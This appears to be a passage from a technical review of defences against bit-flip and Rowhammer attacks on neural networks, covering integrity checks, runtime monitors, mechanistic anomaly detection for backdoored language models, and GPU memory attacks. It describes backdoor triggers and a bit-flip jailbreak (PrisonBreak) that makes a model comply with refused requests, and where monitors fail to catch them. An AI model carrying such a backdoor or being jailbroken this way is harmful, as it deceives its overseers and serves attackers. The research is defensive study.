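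The origin of the DeepAttest and NeuroPots figures is less clear. Chen and colleagues describe no experiments with either defence and, unlike for BitShield, give no results for individual models. Yan and colleagues give NeuroPots a mitigation rate of only 93.3% and 9.7% added running time, and say that they took some of their figures from the defences' own papers. NeuroPots therefore looks clearly better than BitShield at stopping weight corruption in one paper and about equal in the other.

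BitShield's zero accuracy loss is easier to trust because its design leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Chen and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses of all three rivals to changed weights. That can't be right for Aegis, which keeps the original weights. Its loss more likely occurs because an early exit sometimes produces a worse output than the last layer would have.

### Moving the vulnerable bits

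Yan and colleagues observe that most attacks depend on flipping a few exact bits, while random flips rarely matter. Their defence, ObfusBFA, therefore moves those bits to unpredictable places, so an attacker who aims at the old locations hits other bits instead.

To protect code, ObfusBFA first finds the conditional jumps that lower accuracy when reversed, as in the OpenBLAS scan. It then inserts a random number of one-byte instructions that do nothing before each of these jumps, and less often in other places. Inserting seven of these instructions before a vulnerable jump at byte 5,000 moves the jump to byte 5,007. ObfusBFA then repeats the search on the new program and tries another layout if any vulnerable bit is at an address that was vulnerable before.

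To protect weights, ObfusBFA adds neurons whose weights are all zero, or a layer that multiplies every value by 1. Both shift the weights that come after them in memory without changing the network's output. ObfusBFA needs no retraining and, unlike BitShield, no training data, though its search for vulnerable bits does use test images.

ObfusBFA can also protect the shared libraries that frameworks use, which BitShield doesn't cover. In tests with FrameFlip, every network kept its full accuracy. Rebuilding the affected parts of OpenBLAS takes less than a second. Yan and colleagues suggest replacing the program about every ten minutes, so that an attacker doesn't have time to find the new addresses and flip bits there.

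In the direct comparison, on ResNet50 for ImageNet, Yan and colleagues report a mitigation rate of 100% for ObfusBFA and 97.9% for BitShield. ObfusBFA cut running time by 0.55%, while BitShield increased it by 8.22%. The BitShield figures match those in its own paper, so Yan and colleagues probably quoted them. The 97.9% covers attacks on weights as well as code. Both defences score 100% against code attacks, so the comparison shows no advantage for ObfusBFA there.

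The running times are also hard to compare. The 0.55% saving corresponds to 743 milliseconds, which implies a total of about 135 seconds. Yan and colleagues describe this as the time per image, but Chen and colleagues measured 33 milliseconds for the same network, so the 135 seconds probably covers many images. On the other two compiled networks, ObfusBFA added 2.79% and 4.45% to the running time.

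A more important difference is what the attacker knows. BitShield's simulated attackers have a copy of the protected program and can test every bit before they attack. ObfusBFA's attackers know the original network and how the defence works, but they can't see the randomised program. Anyone who obtained a copy of it could repeat the search and find the new addresses. It is reasonable to expect a defender to keep the layout secret, as they would a password, but the 100% result is against a weaker attacker than BitShield's.

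The basic test was also easy to pass, because ObfusBFA rejects any layout that puts a vulnerable bit at an old vulnerable address. An attacker who aims only at the old addresses therefore can't hit a bit on the new list. For this reason, Yan and colleagues also tested attackers who flipped the bits around each old address. Accuracy in the code tests didn't fall, although more programs crashed or stopped responding. However, these attackers searched no more than 77 bytes past the old address. The defence had added 9,989 instructions to ResNet50, enough to move much of its code by thousands of bytes, so they mostly searched the wrong addresses.

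ObfusBFA protected weights less completely. When attackers flipped the bits around each old address, ResNet32's accuracy fell from 84.38% to between 75.05% and 76.62%. Accuracy fell by at least three points in 14 of the 25 combinations of network and search width, although Yan and colleagues see no significant drop in these tests. All 14 would count as successful attacks under BitShield's definition, because ObfusBFA raises no alarm. But they require many more flips than an attack on known addresses, so they are harder to carry out with Rowhammer.

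ObfusBFA can't help against accidental faults, because they aren't targeted at particular bits. It also depends on random flips being nearly harmless. Yan and colleagues put the share of vulnerable bits below 0.01%, but 2.88% of the code bits in compiled models were vulnerable in the BitShield scan. At that rate, a misdirected flip in the code would still have about a 3% chance of reducing the network to guessing.

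Abumandour and colleagues raise a related objection for quantized models, which keep a few small groups of numbers, such as biases, at high precision. Almost any bit flip in these numbers can do serious damage. An attacker who can use any of those flips needs neither the exact addresses that ObfusBFA moves nor the weights that NeuroPots turns into decoys. Abumandour and colleagues did not test their attack against either defence.

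### Measuring power use

*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) checks a network by measuring the processor's power use, without looking at the network's weights, code or answers. The method is for customers who license a model for a small device and can't inspect its internals. Power use varies slightly with the instructions the processor carries out and the numbers it handles, so a changed model should produce a different power trace. The customer records a reference trace before deployment, while the model is known to be intact, and compares later traces with it.

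Paul and Zuzak measured the voltage across a resistor while an intact ResNet20 and a maliciously retrained version processed the same image. The voltage difference was so small that they couldn't tell single traces of the last layer apart, and it became clear only when they averaged 150 traces.

Michscan uses the Mann-Whitney U test to work with fewer measurements. The test ranks two groups of measurements together and calculates how likely that ranking would be if nothing had changed. Suppose five traces from the intact model all resemble the reference more closely than five traces recorded at runtime. If the model were unchanged, the probability of this would be 1 in 252. Paul and Zuzak report probabilities below 0.00001% from five runs of the network, so at least one of their groups must have contained more than five values.

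Paul and Zuzak tested Michscan with four small models on one type of microcontroller. In 1,600 test cases, it detected every change and raised no false alarms. The changes came from planted backdoors, retraining on bad data and injected faults. Backdoors and retraining usually alter many weights at once, which should be easier to detect than a single flipped bit.

Power use also depends on the order in which the processor handles numbers. Michscan might therefore detect a swap of two classes, which never changes SIG's score. But it requires measuring equipment attached to the device, and it assumes that the device runs only one application at a time. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that it can't currently work on commercial cloud services, where customers have no access to power measurements.

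### Checking the arithmetic

A neural network's computation is mostly multiplication of matrices, or tables of numbers. Freivalds' algorithm, a random test, can check such a multiplication without repeating it. To check whether C is the product of A and B, the program picks a random column r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. The two always match if C is correct.

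Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but one flipped bit turns the 50 into 54. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 54) | Detected |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 97) | Detected |

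A test with a random vector r has at most a 1 in 2 chance of missing any given error, so ten independent tests have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing it. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. One test takes about three million, so ten tests add about 3%.

The test can expose errors from damaged instructions, including instructions in a shared library that FrameFlip has corrupted. It doesn't detect a corrupted weight, because the program then multiplies the wrong numbers correctly. The defender can catch corrupted weights too by multiplying the weights by r while the network is intact and storing the result. If a layer's weights are the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and r is (1, 1), the stored values are the column sums, 4 and 6. For the features 5 and 7, the layer should output 19 and 43, which add up to 62, and the stored values also give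 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62. If a bit flip turns the weight 4 into 6, the outputs become 19 and 57, which add up to 76 instead of 62.

This version could catch both failures that SIG's formula handles worst. If the defender also stores the sum of the biases, a huge bias in the last layer changes the layer's total but not the stored one. Swapping two outputs doesn't change a plain sum, but it does change a sum that multiplies each output by a different number. With multipliers of 2 and 5, the outputs 19 and 43 give 253 before a swap and 181 after it.

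Ordinary networks use floating-point numbers, which involve rounding, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than that will pass. The test also covers only the multiplications, so it can miss faults in the steps between them, such as the step that replaces negative totals with zero. Like any check in the program, the comparison needs the kind of protection that BitShield gives SIG, unless the defender runs it elsewhere.

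### What each defence covers

| Defence | Weights | Model's code | Shared libraries | Its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAttest | Yes, if the fingerprint changes | No | No | Only the reference fingerprint is in protected memory |
| NeuroPots | Mainly the decoys | No | No | Only the clean copy is in protected memory |
| Aegis | Limits the damage | No | No | No |
| ObfusBFA | Moves vulnerable bits | Moves vulnerable bits | Moves vulnerable bits | Has no runtime check to disable |
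| Michscan | Yes, on small devices | In principle | In principle | Yes, if the analysis runs on separate equipment |
| Freivalds' test | Only with values stored in advance | Matrix products only | Matrix products only | No |
| BitShield | Yes | Yes | Only if built into the compiled model, or if the damage moves SIG's score | Yes, inside the compiled model |

"Yes" means the defence can detect such corruption, but may not always do so. The entries for Michscan's coverage of code and libraries follow from how it works, since damaged instructions should also change the power trace.

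ObfusBFA makes the bits an attacker needs to flip hard to find, but it raises no alarm if the attacker finds them anyway. Adding BitShield could provide that alarm. SIG's recorded bounds should still apply after ObfusBFA moves the weights, because the added neurons output only zeros and the added layers leave every value unchanged. The code checksum would change with every new layout, so the defender would have to recompute it each time.

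## Tests of similar monitors on mistakes, unfamiliar inputs and backdoors

SIG reduces each decision to one number, so it can miss two swapped digits or a very large bias. Other monitors keep a much fuller record of normal behaviour, such as which neurons respond to each class. Researchers built most of them to find inputs that an intact network gets wrong. Their tests show what a fuller record can detect and how many alarms it raises, but a monitor that finds these inputs well can still be bad at detecting corruption.

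### Patterns of active neurons

In many layers, a neuron outputs either a positive number or zero. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each output is positive, so the outputs 3.2, 0, 0.7 and 1.5 become the pattern 1011. After training, the defender runs the training images through the network again and stores, for each class, the patterns of the images it classified correctly. At runtime, the monitor checks whether the new image's pattern is stored for the class the network predicts, and raises a warning if it isn't.

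Requiring an exact match would flag many ordinary images, so the monitor also accepts patterns close to a stored one. It measures closeness by the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. For example, 1011 and 1001 have a distance of 1. The monitored layer in the digit classifier that Cheng and colleagues tested had 40 neurons, so allowing a distance of up to 2 adds as many as 820 neighbours for every stored pattern.

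The table shows the results for handwritten digits. The classifier got 1.19% of the test images wrong, and the last column is calculated from that rate.

| Allowed distance | Images that raised a warning | Warnings where the answer was wrong | Wrong answers that raised a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

For German traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop sign and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. Exact matching flagged 32.92% of the images. Allowing a distance of 3 reduced this to 4.58%, and the network was wrong on just over half of those images.

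The networks in these tests were intact, so for an integrity check every warning is a false alarm, even when the network's answer was wrong. Even at a distance of 2, the digit monitor would raise 60 false alarms per 10,000 images, whereas SIG at its usual setting raised none on 10,000 test digits.

The patterns should reveal some corruption that SIG cannot detect. If corruption swapped the answers 3 and 8, the monitor would compare the pattern of a 3 with the record for 8 and probably find no match. A huge bias that makes every answer a 3 would create the same mismatch for nearly every input that isn't a 3. The monitor would miss damage in earlier layers that gave an 8 the complete pattern of a 3, because the pattern and the answer would then agree. These predictions follow from the monitor's definition, and the tests don't check them because they used intact networks.

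On/off patterns also ignore size, so a neuron whose output jumps from 30 to 1,000 looks the same as before. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two binary digits per neuron to record which of four ranges the output falls in. A survey, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), notes that the Hamming distance then no longer has a physical meaning. If the ranges are labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11 in order, moving from the second to the third changes two digits, while the bigger move from the first to the third changes only one.

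### Agreement between layers

SelfChecker relies on the observation that a network's earlier layers often indicate the right class, which the final layer sometimes changes to a wrong one. For each layer and class, the defender estimates how densely the layer's outputs for that class's training images cluster around any given point, using kernel density estimation. This method places a small smooth bump at each training image's outputs and adds up the bumps. At runtime, the monitor finds which class has the highest density at the new image's outputs in each of several layers. It raises an alarm if most of those layers indicate a different class from the network's answer. For example, if the network classifies an image as a 1 but five of the seven monitored layers give outputs most like those for a 7, the monitor raises an alarm and suggests 7. The defender chooses the layers beforehand by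 trying different combinations on a separate set of images.

In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues extended the method to adversarial inputs and called the new version SelfChecker++. When an alarm sounds, an image generator trained on the original data produces a cleaner version of the image, and the network classifies that version instead. In one example, the network misread a 7 with a crooked bar as a 1, but read the straightened version correctly. Across three types of network and four image collections, SelfChecker++ raised alarms on 63.10% of wrong predictions and 5.77% of correct ones. It detected an average of 70.09% of adversarial inputs.

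All of these tests used intact networks. At those rates, an uncorrupted network that is right 90% of the time would trigger an alarm on about 11.5% of images, so a single alarm would not be good evidence of corruption. Operators could watch the overall alarm rate instead. If corruption cut accuracy to 50% and those rates stayed the same, the overall alarm rate would triple to about 34%, which would be obvious within a hundred images. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% would raise it only to 13.2%, and operators would need several thousand images to distinguish that from chance. A change in the incoming images could also raise the alarm rate.

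The rates would depend on where the network is damaged. Damage to the last layer leaves the earlier layers' outputs unchanged, so they would still indicate the right class, and SelfChecker++ might catch more than 63.10% of the resulting errors. Damage to the first layer passes through all the others, which may then indicate the same wrong class. Because the method compares densities only with each other, a layer whose outputs are unlike anything in training still indicates some class, even if all the densities are very low. The cleaned-up image would help little, because the same damaged network has to classify it.

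### Rules learned from poisoned examples

In *AntidoteRT*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested their monitor on networks that had been given a backdoor during training. The attacker added a trigger, such as a white square in the corner, to some of the training images and gave those images a false label.

AntidoteRT needs a small set of labelled images, including some with the trigger. It runs them through the network and records the outputs of the second-to-last layer and which images the network misclassified. A decision tree, which sorts examples using a series of thresholds, then turns these records into rules. For example, a rule might be that if neuron 5 is above 2.1 and neuron 12 is at most 0.4, the network has misclassified the image as class 28. Since a poisoned network is accurate on clean images, most of its errors come from the trigger, and the class whose error rule covers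 the most examples is probably the attacker's target. At runtime, AntidoteRT treats an image as poisoned if it satisfies any of the rules for that class.

It then tries to correct the answer. Before deployment, it maps the pixels that contributed most to the wrong answers and subtracts the corresponding map for correct answers, which leaves the location of the trigger. At runtime, it blanks out those pixels and runs the network again. In one example, this changed a traffic sign's label from 28, the attacker's choice, back to the correct 25.

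Usman and colleagues tested the method on four poisoned networks, in which the trigger worked on 94.36% to 99.66% of images. They report better detection and repair than two established methods, STRIP and Neural Cleanse. One trigger was a sunset-like tint that varied from image to image, making it harder to locate than a white square.

The results provide little evidence about bit flips, even though the networks were altered. AntidoteRT learns its rules from the attacked network using examples of the attack, while an integrity check has to recognise damage that it has never seen. A defender could simulate bit flips and learn rules from the errors they cause, but other flips may cause errors that the rules don't cover. Blanking out pixels wouldn't help, because the ordinary images that a damaged network misclassifies contain no trigger.

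### Checking a model on someone else's computer

IBM applied for a patent on a check whose purpose is much closer to BitShield's. *Neural Flow Attestation* (Gu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) describes a customer who trains a network and rents a cloud service to run it. The customer worries that an attacker will plant a backdoor in the network, or that the provider will secretly replace it with a smaller version that is cheaper to run but less accurate.

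Before handing over the network, the customer runs the training data through it and records which neurons respond strongly in each layer. The application calls the record for each input a neural flow. The customer combines the flows for each class and keeps them on a local computer. In the cloud, a recorder inside a trusted execution environment captures the flow for each new input, encrypts it together with the network's answer, and sends it to the customer, who compares it with the stored flows for the same class. The customer also sends a new random number with every input, which the recorder includes in its calculation, so the provider can't send back an old flow from before the network changed.

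This arrangement has the right structure for detecting corruption because it compares a record from the intact network with a runtime measurement from the one that may have changed, on a machine that an attacker in the cloud can't reach. How far a flow must deviate before it counts as suspicious is unresolved. Flows differ from image to image even in an intact network, so the tolerance has to be wide, and a small change in one weight may stay within it. The application also lists adversarial inputs among the things the check should detect, so the customer can't tell from a deviation whether the network or the input is at fault.

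The customer could settle that by sending a training image again. An intact network should reproduce its earlier flow almost exactly, so the tolerance for that image could be far narrower. The application only proposes how to build such a check, so it can't establish how many altered networks the check would catch.

### Rerunning the monitors

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, examined whether published results for such monitors could be replicated independently. They chose SelfChecker and DeepInfer, and added Prophecy, the rule-learning tool on which AntidoteRT is based.

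DeepInfer starts with a condition on the network's output and works back through the layers to infer conditions on the input. For a network that predicts diabetes, one of these might be a limit on a patient's blood-sugar reading. At runtime, DeepInfer predicts that the network's answer is wrong if the input violates too many of these conditions. Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, reported a recall of 0.98 for accurate models, compared with 0.59 for SelfChecker.

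Pinconschi and colleagues reproduced SelfChecker's results with only minor differences, but on just one network because the published files contained no others. On CIFAR10, SelfChecker raised alarms on 63.99% of wrong predictions and 2.97% of correct ones. DeepInfer, whose published files covered 29 models for tabular data, was harder to reproduce. The results matched for the eight models that predict diabetes or house prices, but not for the 21 that deal with bank customers or credit. The scripts differed from model to model, and some loaded values that the original team had calculated earlier. Pinconschi and colleagues gave up on reproducing a second set of DeepInfer results because it had so many problems.

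They then tried each monitor on the other's data. SelfChecker crashed on tabular data and DeepInfer crashed on images, so both needed code changes. Prophecy ran on both types of data without modification. The table gives the results after the changes as Matthews correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance.

| Monitor | Average score, tabular data | Score, CIFAR10 | Time to check 10,000 images |
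|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | 0.62 | 29 seconds |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | 0.68 | 1,353 seconds |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.06 | 26 seconds |

Some monitors failed completely on individual models, which the averages don't show. DeepInfer scored 0 on three models because it accepted every prediction. On one credit model, SelfChecker missed all 33 wrong predictions and flagged 10 of the 67 correct ones. Prophecy did badly on images because the network made few mistakes on its training data, so Prophecy had too few examples of mistakes to learn from. When Pinconschi and colleagues balanced the training examples, Prophecy's score rose from 0.06 to 0.50.

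The monitors' ranking is less reliable than the table suggests, because their scores aren't all based on the same set of wrong predictions. For the first bank model, the study lists 202 wrong predictions out of 1,058, but SelfChecker's score is based on 538, DeepInfer's on 648 and Prophecy's on 232. DeepInfer's score on CIFAR10 also uses the wrong count, 4,401 instead of the 1,955 wrong predictions the network made. SelfChecker's 0.68 on CIFAR10 is more trustworthy, since it follows from the same counts as the reproduced result.

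These tests all used intact networks, so their results could mislead someone who wants to detect corruption. DeepInfer, for example, derives its conditions once from the intact network and then checks only the input, so its verdicts would not change if a bit flip later corrupted the network. The version adapted for images checks an inner layer instead, so it could detect damage before that layer but not after it.

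Running time is another obstacle. SelfChecker took about 135 milliseconds per image on a 48-core server, and preparing it used about 43 gigabytes of memory. BitShield added less than 3 milliseconds to the slowest model in its tests, although on different hardware.

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, acknowledge that researchers don't yet fully understand how widely such monitors work. They recommend testing each monitor before deployment, for instance by checking that it flags artificially altered data. An integrity check needs a similar test with artificially altered weights and instructions, which Chen and colleagues ran on BitShield.

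### Normal behaviour in human concepts

An alarm based on neuron patterns gives operators little idea of what went wrong. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) describe normal behaviour in words instead. They use CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned images. CLIP converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, and a picture and a suitable caption get similar lists.

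The first step is to find a formula that converts the features of the network under test, a ResNet18 with ten classes of animals and vehicles, into CLIP's numbers. The formula makes it possible to test whether the network's features for an image are closer to one concept than to another, for example to "wheels" than to "ears". With 18 concepts, this gives an 18-by-18 grid of yes-or-no answers for each image. Averaging the grids of many correctly classified trucks summarises how the network normally recognises a truck. At runtime, the monitor compares a new image's grid with the average grids for correct and incorrect decisions, and flags the image if its grid is closer to the average for incorrect ones.

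The monitor was right about 80% of the time on both ordinary mistakes and adversarial inputs. If it also misjudged about 20% of correctly classified images, it would raise around 200,000 false alarms per million of those images, far too many to use it alone.

Hu and colleagues tested an intact network, but another of their results is relevant to corruption. They could often tell whether an error arose in the layers that produce the features or in the last layer. About 90% of the adversarial errors came from the feature layers, compared with about 40% of ordinary mistakes. The same comparison might help operators locate damage. If an image's features still indicated wheels and metal but the network answered "frog", the fault would probably be in the last layer.

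### Mechanistic anomaly detection in language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to language models. It aims to flag an answer that a model reached by an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks acceptable. Researchers usually test it on models they have trained to misbehave under certain conditions.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes tests of anomaly detectors on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models were trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to tell the two groups apart on harder questions with new names.

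Detectors for this task are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but it had the advantage of seeing the unlabelled test questions in advance, including the abnormal ones. Detectors that saw only normal questions, as an integrity check would, did slightly worse. On Llama, average scores were below 0.8 for everything except arithmetic, and many were close to chance.

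Johnston and colleagues tried a wide range of measurements, including the size of the gradient at different points in the model, which is the one most similar to SIG's score. None worked for every model and task. Tasks that were hard for one method tended to be hard for the others, so combining several detectors might help less than hoped. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and most tasks became harder when the researchers added more names. The detectors had probably been detecting the name in the prompt rather than the faulty reasoning.

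*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports the best recent results. Its method needs a small set of trusted examples on which the model is known to work normally. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and measures how well each copy still supports the original answers. If the answers to two inputs depend on the same internal process, the same alterations should reduce support for both. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, where a higher number means the copy gives the original answer less support.

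| Copy of the model | Trusted example | Ordinary input | Input with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The ordinary input has a correlation of 0.96 with the trusted example. The input with the trigger has a correlation of 0, which suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way. In practice, the method combines an input's correlations with many trusted examples into one score.

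The method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor tested on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One backdoor activated when a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The method scored 0.982 on it, while the best of four detectors that examine the model's internal outputs scored 0.761. Another model had extra training to make triggered and normal inputs look alike internally. The method separated them perfectly, while the best of the other detectors scored 0.910.

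Keenan and colleagues also tested image classifiers with 25 combinations of backdoor and dataset. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that disables a fully effective backdoor without reducing accuracy scores 1. Their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. For each detector, they chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest score, which a defender could not do without knowing which images had triggers. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

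A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. Keenan and colleagues say the threshold can be set to accept a false-alarm rate of, for example, 5% on the trusted examples. At that rate, a million ordinary inputs would produce 50,000 false alarms. Their method also requires many runs of the model, so they suggest first using a monitor that needs less computation, then applying theirs only to the inputs the first monitor flags.

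Keenan and colleagues explain the results by arguing that a hidden backdoor has to rely on weights that hardly affect ordinary answers, since it would otherwise reduce the model's accuracy and be noticed. That may not be true of every backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models that had learned harmless triggers during their original training, and argues that such backdoors may work through the model's normal machinery. Detectors that look for unusual internal outputs could then miss them. Keenan and colleagues' method doesn't use internal outputs, but they added their language-model backdoors by further training, so their results don't show whether it would detect a trigger that shares the model's normal machinery.

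The explanation fits bit flips even less well, because a flip that wrecks a model's accuracy must change something that ordinary answers depend on. All of these language-model tests also changed the inputs and kept the weights fixed, whereas corruption changes the weights and leaves the inputs as they were.

To use the method against corruption, a defender would also have to decide which weights to copy. If the copies come from the running model, any damage also affects the trusted examples, and a model that gives every input the same answer might show high correlations throughout. Copies made before deployment would avoid this problem, but a defender with an intact copy could compare the two models' answers directly, which takes one extra run instead of many.

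## Evidence from current hardware and deployed services

Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on a server processor, but most deployed networks run on graphics processors (GPUs) and other specialised chips. Bits can flip in the memory of these chips too, and the chips can miscalculate. The software that turns a model's output into an answer can also be wrong from the day it is deployed.

### Rowhammer on graphics processors

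*GPUHammer* describes the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of memory. The researchers searched four of its memory banks and found eight bits they could flip. They tried four of these bits on five ImageNet classifiers running in PyTorch with 16-bit weights. For each bit and classifier, they made 50 attempts, hitting a different weight each time, and reported the worst result.

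Two of the bits changed the top bit of a weight's exponent, which sets the weight's magnitude. One flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, slightly worse than guessing among 1,000 classes. With one of these two bits, the classifiers lost over 99% of their accuracy on average within eight attempts. The other two bits changed only a weight's finer digits, and no classifier lost more than 0.08 percentage points of accuracy.

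None of the eight bits lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack did little damage to models that use that format. The researchers also found no flips on two other Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, and could not determine why.

BitShield could not have protected these classifiers because it covers only compiled models, but SIG's formula suggests how a similar check would have performed. The damaging flip multiplies a typical 16-bit weight by 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. In an early layer, a weight that large would probably push the features far above SIG's upper bound. It could also cause an overflow in later calculations, since the format cannot hold numbers above 65,504, and detection would then depend on how the defender handles NaN. SIG would probably miss the same flip in the last layer, where it leaves the features unchanged. That layer holds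 about 8% of the weights in ResNet50 for ImageNet, so roughly one random flip in twelve would land there.

### Error-correcting memory

The *GPUHammer* attack assumes that the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) is off. ECC stores a few extra bits with each small group of data, which lets the memory correct one flipped bit in the group and detect two. On the A6000, turning ECC on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that GPUs with the same type of memory as the A6000 commonly have ECC off by default, and that cloud customers can turn it off themselves.

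*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger attack from the same group. With ECC off, it flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation GPUs, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the earlier attack. The new rate is about 8 to 44 bits per million, within the range of 0.16 to 64.54 per million that Chen and colleagues simulated for BitShield. The simulated memory was therefore a reasonable stand-in for these GPUs, at least in the number of flippable bits.

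ECC would still have corrected nearly all of the roughly 189,000 flips that Lin and colleagues found in the banks they searched on the four GPUs. The exceptions, about 0.4% of the flips, were 387 pairs that ECC could detect but not correct and two groups of three that could corrupt data silently. An uncorrectable pair stops the GPU until somebody resets it, and with ECC on, the attack caused about one such failure an hour on the A6000. The researchers also took full control of the host computer despite ECC. An attacker with that much control could change a model's weights directly, without flipping bits, or switch off a check running on the same machine.

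A security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, passes on Nvidia's advice. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but not as a complete remedy, and says a driver update alone doesn't solve the problem. It also advises operators to isolate the GPU from the host's memory and monitor how many errors ECC corrects. A sudden rise in corrected errors could warn of an attack before any weight has changed, whereas a semantic check can react only once the damage affects a decision.

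Attackers can also flip bits in DDR5 main memory, the successor to the DDR4 used in the BitShield study. *TFL* (2026), a paper on bit-flip attacks against language models, cites an attack called Phoenix that does this reliably.

### How few flips ruin a language model

Abumandour and colleagues attacked ten quantized networks without knowing any of their weights. Six were convolutional networks, and four were language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. They compared flipping random bits anywhere in a network with flipping random bits in the few numbers that quantized models keep at high precision. In the table, "chance" means the network did no better than always giving the most common answer. For the language models, this was 25% accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

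| Networks | Random flips anywhere | Random flips in high-precision numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional networks | After 64 flips, median accuracy almost unchanged on five of the six | Chance in at least 89.8% of runs within 32 flips |
| Four language models | Chance in at most 12.5% of runs after 64 flips | Chance in at least 81.5% of runs within 64 flips |

Qwen2.5-1.5B was the hardest language model to ruin, with a median of 24 flips per successful run. These figures assume that the attacker can flip every bit they choose. On a real desktop, where the attacker could use only the bits that were flippable in its memory, about 65 flips landed in each language model. Median accuracy fell to 25% on all four, and none of them crashed. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 21.6%.

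The BitShield tests did not cover accidental bit flips. The closest available evidence comes from the results for flips anywhere in a network, where even 64 flips usually did little harm because almost all of them landed in 8-bit weights. An operator of quantized models who worries only about accidents therefore needs a semantic check less than one who worries about attackers.

Abumandour and colleagues tested two defences related to BitShield, but not BitShield itself, on the convolutional networks. One of them, Ranger, records the largest value each layer produces on a sample of training data and cuts off anything higher at runtime. It had no effect on the attack's success rate. In 91% of the layers, the recorded range was the full range of the 8-bit format, so no value could exceed it.

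This result supports the suspicion that SIG's upper bound would catch less in a quantized model, but doesn't confirm it, because SIG adds up all the features and the total can be abnormal even if each one is within its limit. For example, if a layer has 100 features that cannot exceed 6 and normally add up to about 150, corruption that pushes 60 of them to the limit raises the total to at least 360. The damage in these attacks did spread widely. In ResNet18, one flip in a high-precision number typically changed 54% of the network's internal values by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an ordinary weight.

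The other defence, DeepDyve, runs a smaller network alongside the main one and repeats the calculation when their answers differ. It raised a false alarm on 9% of inputs while both networks were intact. After 20 bit flips in each network, it flagged more than 96%. Repeating the calculation didn't help because the weights were still wrong, but operators who saw the rate jump that much would know to reload the model. Comparing the networks' answers can evidently reveal severe damage without any record of the original bits.

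Subtler changes are likely to be harder to detect. PrisonBreak, one of the earlier attacks that Abumandour and colleagues list, jailbreaks a language model with at most 25 chosen bit flips, so that it complies with requests it was trained to refuse. As with a backdoor, a semantic check may have nothing abnormal to measure until someone makes such a request. The tests of mechanistic anomaly detection don't show whether a monitor would detect the change then, because they didn't alter the weights.

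Language models also have a KV cache, which an image classifier doesn't. As a model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for each word in this cache and reuses them for every later word. Requests that begin with the same text can share these results. The temporary values that Chen and colleagues left out of their tests last for only one image, but a bit flip in the KV cache can affect a whole conversation or several users' requests. A checksum of the weights and code would still match, and SIG would raise an alarm only if the damaged cache changed the total size of the features enough.

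Researchers have also begun to design detectors specifically for these models. *LM-Fix* (2025), for example, combines bit-flip detection with rapid recovery.

### Processors that calculate wrongly

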